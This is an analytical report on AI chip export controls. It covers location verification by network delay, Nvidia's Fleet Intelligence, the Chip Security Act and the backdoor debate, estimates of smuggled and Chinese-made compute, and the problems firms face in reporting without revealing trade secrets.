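The H100 already has the main feature needed for location verification, a built-in key. Nvidia added it for a different purpose, to let customers check that a processor was genuine before sending it confidential data. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that researchers have used this feature to build a basic location check. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as reference points.

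The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can do this without new hardware, but much weaker evidence about how often the system would raise false alarms across 100,000 chips or how it would perform against an operator trying to defeat it.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the basic software that runs on the chip. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at about $25,000 per landmark. The higher figure is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget, and Nvidia could pay it from the sale of a few hundred servers.

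Google already seems to do something similar with the AI chips it designs for itself. Two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks these chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests the method can work on a large scale, but Google has an easier task than BIS because it owns the chips, the buildings and the network between them, and its data centre managers have no reason to fake a reply.

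Nvidia introduced its product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the product could identify the country the chips were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Customers install a program on their servers, and the program collects data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the two newer generations get a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine, and many of the chips already smuggled are Hoppers.

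Installing the program was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would be mandatory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying it wants to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

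Nvidia did not announce a starting date or explain exactly how it would establish a chip's location for a BIS audit, although Avellar and Grunewald report that it has been developing a method based on reply times to its own servers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company had disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported 136,000.

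A cloud company would find Nvidia's data harder to falsify than a signed form, but BIS would still depend on Nvidia, which wants to keep its customers. BIS could run some landmarks itself, or have an independent auditor run them, and compare the results with Nvidia's.

### Decoys, stolen keys and silent chips

Delay-based verification shows where the key is, and officials infer that the chip is in the same place. If somebody extracted the key, another device near the landmark could respond in place of a chip that was elsewhere. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Nvidia did not design this security to withstand advanced laboratory attacks on the chip.

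The server's main processor is another possible weak point, because most AI chips can't communicate with a landmark directly and need it to pass the messages on. The design outline says this processor must not be able to copy the key or use it from a distance. Otherwise the landmark might measure the distance to the main processor while the AI chip was somewhere else.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without a stored key. Every chip leaves the factory slightly different, and these differences affect the order in which its parts finish a task. Their program makes the parts race each other and records the finishing order as a fingerprint. A starting number, or seed, changes the race each time, so an operator can't just save one answer and send it again.

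They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight runs from each set of ten as a reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better of two runs, they matched every chip.

Tee and Happel say the method needs testing on many more chips, at different temperatures and over time. Timing may be a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would add 2,900 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A fingerprint could still confirm a chip's identity, but it could limit the chip's distance only if the program took almost exactly the same time on every run and nobody could speed it up.

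The simplest way to avoid a ping is to leave the chip switched off, as it would be in a warehouse or on a ship. A chip also cannot respond if its owner has blocked the connection. Transformer reports that smuggling usually happens in transit, before the chip has ever been online in its approved location. In the Megaspeed case, pinging could have identified processors that were running in Malaysia, but it could not have located the ones still in boxes.

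Officials can learn something when a chip fails to respond to a location check, if they know which chips to expect. A registry of individual chips, with their owners and locations, would let BIS notice, for example, that 5,000 chips had arrived in Malaysia in March and that 2,000 of them had still not responded by June. The owner would then have to explain why. Without a registry, nobody would know that the 2,000 chips were missing from the results.

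Avellar and Grunewald suggest a physical test. BIS would choose chips at random from a registry and ask the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would have little time to bring them back. Data centres already replace faulty chips, though in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced only about 0.45% a year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so the test would work better as a follow-up to suspicious results than as a routine check.

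IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter most companies that care about getting caught, including shell companies with a business to protect. It is less confident about deterring a government that is willing to spend heavily and does not care about getting caught. An operator with thousands of smuggled chips would also have to fake thousands of replies, month after month, and one mistake could expose the rest.

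### What the Chip Security Act would require

No US law required location verification as of early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced its own version a few days later. The original bill called for a location verification mechanism on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law.

In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) then widened the choice of methods. It accepted regular site audits, pinging, or other methods that the Commerce Secretary approved. It also accepted certifications from American companies that could show they had kept continuous control of their chips, which could suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia.

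The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main requirements:

- Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.
- The mechanism can use software, firmware or hardware, or it can be a physical measure such as a periodic site audit.
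- Within the same year, the department must write a rule that makes companies tell BIS when the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a prohibited country. The rule must allow time to check or repair the mechanism, and must also cover signs of tampering.
- The department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

Reports about the bill often don't mention that it allows a choice of methods. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, says that chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced processors. Under the March text, the Commerce Department could accept site audits instead and never require a chip to answer a ping. Audits would work for chips in storage or offline, but "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

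The reporting requirement could matter more than the choice of technology. If a chip stopped responding and the company had not fixed the problem within a reasonable time, it would have to tell BIS, even without evidence of smuggling. Unlike the monthly sales reports, these reports would cover problems that arose after delivery. Their number would depend heavily on the false alarm rate.

The bill appears not to cover chips already abroad unless someone moves them to another country or transfers them. If it became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the first requirements. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so improved hardware might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

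By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Supporters wanted it there because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, although its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring location verification.

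Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, and he gave it on 3 December, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the bill had changed very little. She described the mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies would still have an alternative to pinging. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill and send it to the president.

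### The dispute over backdoors

Opponents of the bill say a location requirement could create a backdoor (a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security), or at least give attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the requirement with the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in the 1990s. The chip would have let officials decode encrypted phone calls, but only one commercial phone included it.

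Supporters reply that a landmark collects much less information than the Clipper chip would have revealed, because it only receives a signed random number and measures how long the reply takes. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that pinging would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with the chip. This is a good answer to the comparison with phone tapping, but it addresses the worry about attackers less fully, because a badly written program could have flaws even if its purpose was harmless. Under the design outline, owners would also have to change their firewalls to let the messages through, which a bank or a defence ministry may be reluctant to do.

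The argument became international in 2025, when Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Transformer links their concerns to the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely, and argued that both were a bad idea. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about Nvidia, since it preferred Chinese chips. But a foreign customer without that motive could still ask what else the US government might require once every chip had to report to a server.

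The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working in certain places). The passage does not prohibit Nvidia from adding such a mechanism or Congress from requiring one later.

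At least one supporter, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill, wants to go further. He has said that next year he will propose requiring each advanced chip to check that it has a valid licence before it connects. Opponents can reasonably cite this as evidence that location checks might lead to stronger controls, though supporters can reply that Congress would have to debate and pass his proposal separately.

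Industry groups also expect to lose customers. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

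The satellite comparison is probably a stronger argument against strict licensing than against location checks. A satellite maker could avoid months of waiting for a licence by avoiding American parts, whereas a buyer who avoided Nvidia would mainly escape a location check and would have to accept a less powerful chip. Huawei's sales inside China are also weak evidence that a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would reject Nvidia over tracking. Supporters think location checks could help exports, because BIS might approve more sales to a risky country if it could see that the chips had stayed there. But the bill does not guarantee more approvals, so buyers may only get another requirement on top of the licence.

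The semiconductor industry's claim that the technology might not work has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. Infobae reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But by the end of November Nvidia was requiring foreign customers to use its location software. The company would now have difficulty arguing that finding a chip's country is infeasible, though it could still say that nobody has shown how well the method works against a determined smuggler.

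The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-resistant hardware, but supports starting with software checks because the hardware needs much more research. This seems reasonable if officials treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. Making chips shut down whenever a check failed would be much riskier, since a damaged cable could then take a hospital's data centre offline.

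### What location leaves unknown

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Suppose the H100s in Johor respond to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds every day for a year, and nobody has tampered with them. The responses would be the same if the operator began renting the chips to a developer from Shanghai in June.

Location checks can also miss a sale. If the operator sold the data centre and its chips to a Chinese-owned company, the chips would keep responding from the same place. BIS would need a registry or a report from the seller to learn that the owner had changed, and records from the data centre to learn who was using the machines.

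Pinging also cannot show whether a chip is training a model, running one for customers or recommending videos. Dataquest says that a recent version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what kind of work a chip was doing. But these methods would bring officials much closer to the information that cloud companies and their customers most want to keep secret.

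## How much computing power escapes the count?

Officials can check a chip's location only if they know the chip exists, and no government has a complete list. The best public estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100 equivalents. This unit is based on the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software.

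To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each amount by the model's estimated price. If Nvidia earned $3 billion from H100s in a quarter, a price of $25,000 would mean 120,000 chips, while $30,000 would mean 100,000.

Nvidia's chief executive has given a few totals that can be used to check the method. Epoch AI's model estimate was that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but he put the number at 3 million. The difference of 460,000 chips would amount to about a million H100 equivalents if they were all B200s. Nvidia could resolve the discrepancy from its sales records, but it does not have to publish them.

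Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google mainly uses its TPUs or rents them out, so there is usually no sale to report. The foundries' quarterly reports to BIS also leave out approved designers such as Google's parent company. TPUs provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, and this is largely missing from BIS's routine reports without anyone having broken a rule.

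### Chips sold before tracking began

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia begin in 2022. Epoch AI considers earlier chips a small part of the total because AI chips typically last three to six years and sales have grown quickly.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that the data centre chips it sold in the two years to January 2022 make up less than 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power. Its data centre business earned about $17.3 billion in that period, enough to buy 1.73 million A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 each. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's computing power, so these would equal about 550,000 H100s. The real figure must be lower, because the revenue also covered networking equipment and weaker chips, and some of the A100s will have failed since. Google's older TPUs are harder to estimate, because Epoch AI tracks them only from 2023.

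These old chips make up little of the world total, but 550,000 H100 equivalents would still be more than 700 times the threshold in the remote-access rule. A government could build a secret reserve from chips that predate any registry.

The gap also depends on when a government starts its registry. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the start of the year. If a registry opened in January 2027, more than 40 million H100 equivalents would already be in use, and officials would have to find most of them through declarations and inspections. Each year of delay makes this harder. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

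### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate smuggling from the traders and court cases they can see. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) produced the best-known early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their estimate as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

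Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. China does not prohibit the sale of chips under U.S. export controls, so sellers advertise and can be found. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11, one of which described a single order for 2,000 chips.

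The model allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the middle of both ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each would have sold about 118,000. The two lowest values give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two highest give 1.8 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the volume per seller, which reporters could rarely verify.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines this approach with a second one that starts outside China, using cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure for allegations that might be wrong and increased it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but allowed for anything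 from 10% to 80%.

The estimate based on cases had a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the one based on the Chinese market had a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled by end of 2025 | H100 equivalents by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
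| ChinaTalk | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS assumptions would affect all three. Epoch AI's list of cases is more independent, but the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of its total. The Megaspeed entry consists of about 50,000 processors, the difference between the 136,000 the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its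 sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those 50,000 went to China.

Smugglers have now pleaded guilty, so Nvidia's claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, is no longer tenable. Nvidia later said that recent court cases involved less than 0.5%, which is compatible with Epoch AI's 3% if most smugglers avoid prosecution. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the uncertainty is a reason to require customer checks at cloud companies, because otherwise the US government cannot know how much computing power China uses.

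None of these estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company whose staff carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia and trained a model on rented servers there. The company first signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, then registered one in Malaysia at the data centre's request.

### Chips made in China

Huawei does not need American permission to sell a Chinese-made chip in China, and BIS receives no report of the sale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips will equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei will add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

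The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. One of its systems has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

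Since outsiders cannot see the foundry's wafer records, Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the supply of memory. It estimated that Huawei could equip 750,000 chips with slower, easier-to-obtain memory. Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory would support another 510,000, and Chinese high-bandwidth memory about 240,000. The total of about 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. The figure of 572,000 chips shipped in the first half of the year also seems compatible with that total, if production speeds up as expected.

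The US Commerce Department put the number of Ascend chips for 2025 at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000, four times as many. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Many others contained foreign memory or silicon from TSMC, such as the dies in the Sophgo case. The higher estimate is the relevant one for measuring how much computing power China has, while the lower one is a better guide to what its factories can make alone.

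Other Chinese firms have added little so far. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's computing power. It was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

China's share of world chip production is small, but one developer doesn't need a large share. Huawei's output for 2026 equals about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government directed most of those chips to one company, that company could have a very large cluster that doesn't appear in any American sales record.

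### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Each group of chips processes a different part of the data, and the groups combine their results after every step. If the connections are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

Suppose a model trained across multiple sites has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each takes up two bytes. A full set is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange a full set after every step, the chips will be idle 94% of the time. If the sites exchange it only once every 500 steps, the chips will be idle about 3% of the time.

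Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that less frequent exchanges could work. In their method, DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Training across eight groups worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse. In 2025, Google researchers found that this loss of quality shrank as models grew, in tests of up to 10 billion parameters.

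In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method over the internet to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. The chips were busy about 96% of the time when all the servers were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the threshold above which a developer must report a model to the European Commission. The run showed that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but not how well it would work for a frontier model.

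If the 83% figure held at a larger scale, hiding a cluster this way would sacrifice fairly little computing power. A developer could put 700 H100s at each of 50 sites, for 35,000 in total, and the cluster would do as much work as about 29,000 chips in a single building. Each site would need only about one megawatt and would fall below the remote-access threshold of 758 H100s. BIS would add the sites together if they pooled their work, but it would first have to discover that they were connected. Running a finished model is even easier to spread across sites, because separate copies can answer different users without exchanging data.

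The developer would still need to buy or rent 35,000 chips, so Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings.

### What an electricity reading shows

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also use electricity. The data centre therefore draws about 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

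If an inspector reads 50 megawatts on the meter of a data centre full of H100s, the calculation is:

50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 36,000 chips

This assumes the chips are running at full load. If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws only 60% of the full amount, or 0.84 kilowatts, the same reading fits about 60,000 chips. The difference of 24,000 chips is more than thirty times the remote-access threshold. Taking readings over several weeks would help, since a busy data centre is likely to approach full load at some point. But an operator can deliberately limit the power, and chips that are switched off draw no power.

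The inspector also needs to know which chips are inside. OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing used at the end of each year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100 equivalents.

| End of year | Power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
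| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 920 |

Fifty megawatts would correspond to about 26,000 H100 equivalents at the 2023 rate and about 46,000 at the 2025 rate. Epoch AI calculated the computing power partly from the electricity, so these rates depend on its assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using. The rates will change again as new chips arrive. Nvidia claims its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

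An electricity reading is therefore most useful for catching large lies. An operator that declares 5,000 H100s but draws 50 megawatts is using far more power than those chips should need, whereas one that declares 36,000 at the same draw could have thousands more without the reading revealing them.

### Satellite images, grid connections and customs data

Satellite images show the cooling equipment outside a data centre, though not the chips inside. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how much power the servers could use. Epoch AI does this for large data centres, and also uses building permits and company statements. It puts the chance that its estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure at 80%, so a site that appears to hold 36,000 chips could easily have 24,000 or 54,000.

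Amazon provided a partial test of this work. Epoch AI used data from two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi to model the total number of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. It estimated 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which was within the range but meant the estimate was about a third too high. The error may have come from assumptions about Amazon's other sites rather than from these two.

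Amazon had announced both sites and wanted investors to know about them. Epoch AI says its collection of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. This record gives little idea of how many sites analysts would find if the owners were trying to hide them.

Aerial images have exposed some undeclared equipment. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, published photographs of 35 gas turbines at the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had applied for permits for only 15. The building's location and purpose were already public knowledge, however. Finding an unknown data centre is much harder, because a warehouse with a large cooling system could also be used to store frozen food.

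Grid connection records can identify a large site before it opens and show the most power it can take from the grid. Developers sometimes apply for connections in several places for one project, so counting applications can greatly overstate how much they will build. A site with its own generators, like the one in Memphis, can use more power than its grid connection provides.

Customs data are better for detecting smuggling than for counting chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the whole gap were AI servers at normal prices, it would represent roughly 65,000 to 90,000 chips. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

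Customs categories are also broad enough that laptops and AI servers can fall under the same trade code. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysian demand for laptops seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Individual shipping records can give investigators a specific company to visit, unlike national totals, but they cover far less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

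### Why a perfect count would not measure capability

A chip count leaves out improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 36,000 H100s to train today would take 4,500 in two years.

A count also doesn't show how much computing power goes to training models and how much to running them. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and running its models for customers. It could change that split without buying more chips. Even within research and development, the training run that produces the finished model uses a small part of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on evidence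 from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and explains that companies first use much of their computing power on experiments.

Counting only the chips used for the final training run can make a model look cheaper than it was. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have drawn less than 3 megawatts. DeepSeek said its published cost left out earlier research and experiments. An inspector who found only those chips would have correctly estimated the computing power needed to train V3 once the developers knew how, but would have underestimated the total needed to develop it.

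Someone who copies a model can avoid most of this expense. Many developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

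China's progress shows that chips and capability are only loosely connected. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 9% if Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is right. Yet their models have trailed the leading American models by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Rented chips, better algorithms and distillation could help explain this, but no one can tell from a chip count how much each contributed.

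Critics of chip monitoring can reasonably conclude that it will lose value as efficiency improves. If a dangerous capability needs a large cluster this year and a dozen servers a few years later, officials will eventually have to watch so many buyers that the system becomes unworkable.

Supporters can point out that the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, and use them to build stronger models rather than to use fewer chips. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, where the companies with the most computing power are based. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer also needs chips to run many copies of a model at once, even if it got the model for free.

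The supporters seem right about who will reach a new capability first, and the critics about how long other developers will stay behind. A government has to decide which of these it cares about before setting a threshold. BIS would have to lower its threshold from 758 H100s to about 95, or only twelve servers, within two years to keep catching the same training run while efficiency doubles every eight months. If it wanted to watch only the most advanced developers, it could raise the threshold as their clusters grew.

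## How can firms report without giving away trade secrets?

A threshold of 95 H100s would require many more companies to report than a threshold of 758 would. Each would have to give a government information it keeps secret from other companies.

| Company | What it wants to hide | What somebody could do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Its customers, and its yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) | A rival could approach the customers, and a customer could estimate what a chip costs to make and demand a lower price |
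| Seller | Its prices, and how it divides scarce chips among buyers | A buyer could demand someone else's discount or delivery date |
| Cloud company | Its client list | A competitor could offer the same clients a better deal |
| AI developer | The size and location of its clusters | A rival could guess when the next model is coming, and a spy or saboteur would know where to go |

How much a report hurts a company depends on who reads it. Nvidia would not want AMD to see what a cloud company pays for an H200, but it loses little if a BIS official sees the price and keeps it confidential. A developer may worry less about competitors, who can often read about a large cluster in the news, than about a foreign government that wants to steal its model weights. A Chinese company that rents chips through a reseller in Malaysia may most want to hide this from BIS itself. A promise of confidentiality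 from BIS should therefore satisfy Nvidia, but it will satisfy the developer only if BIS can keep hackers out, and it will not reassure the Chinese company.

### The 2021 request for chip data

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage stopped production at American car plants, and US officials suspected that some companies were hoarding chips. The Commerce Department asked the whole industry for data. Answering was voluntary, so the responses are the best evidence of what chip companies will choose to tell a government.

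The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) came out on 24 September and gave companies until 8 November to answer. It contained 13 questions for companies that make or distribute chips and 13 for companies that use them. BIS asked the makers for some very sensitive information:

- the three largest customers for each of the products with the longest backlogs, and each customer's share of sales
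- stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming goods, in days
- how the company divides its output when it cannot meet demand
- whether it has spare capacity, and whether it plans to expand

The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) lists pricing among the topics of the US request, but none of the published questions asked for a price.

Companies did not have to answer. But Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, threatened to compel them under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national-security law, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*.

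A company could file a confidential version of its answers with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alongside a public one, but it had to mark the sensitive pages and explain the legal basis for keeping them secret. The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* promised in one part to protect confidential business information. Elsewhere it gave "no assurances of confidentiality" and said that the public would be able to see everything submitted as a comment, regardless of what the company had requested. BIS may have meant only the public versions, but a company's lawyers would still have had good reason to worry.

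### Objections from Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said in October that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said that chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. The opposition Kuomintang still argued that the US request for data violated Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. One TSMC investor asked a court to stop the company from naming its customers to foreign governments.

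South Korea raised its concerns directly with the US government. Kim (2021) quotes the trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, as saying that the request was "vast" in scope and included trade secrets. He made the same complaint to the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, in Paris. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Expresses "Great Concern" to US USTR Representative*, the American side replied that it was trying to fix the shortage and would review Korea's concerns with the relevant departments.

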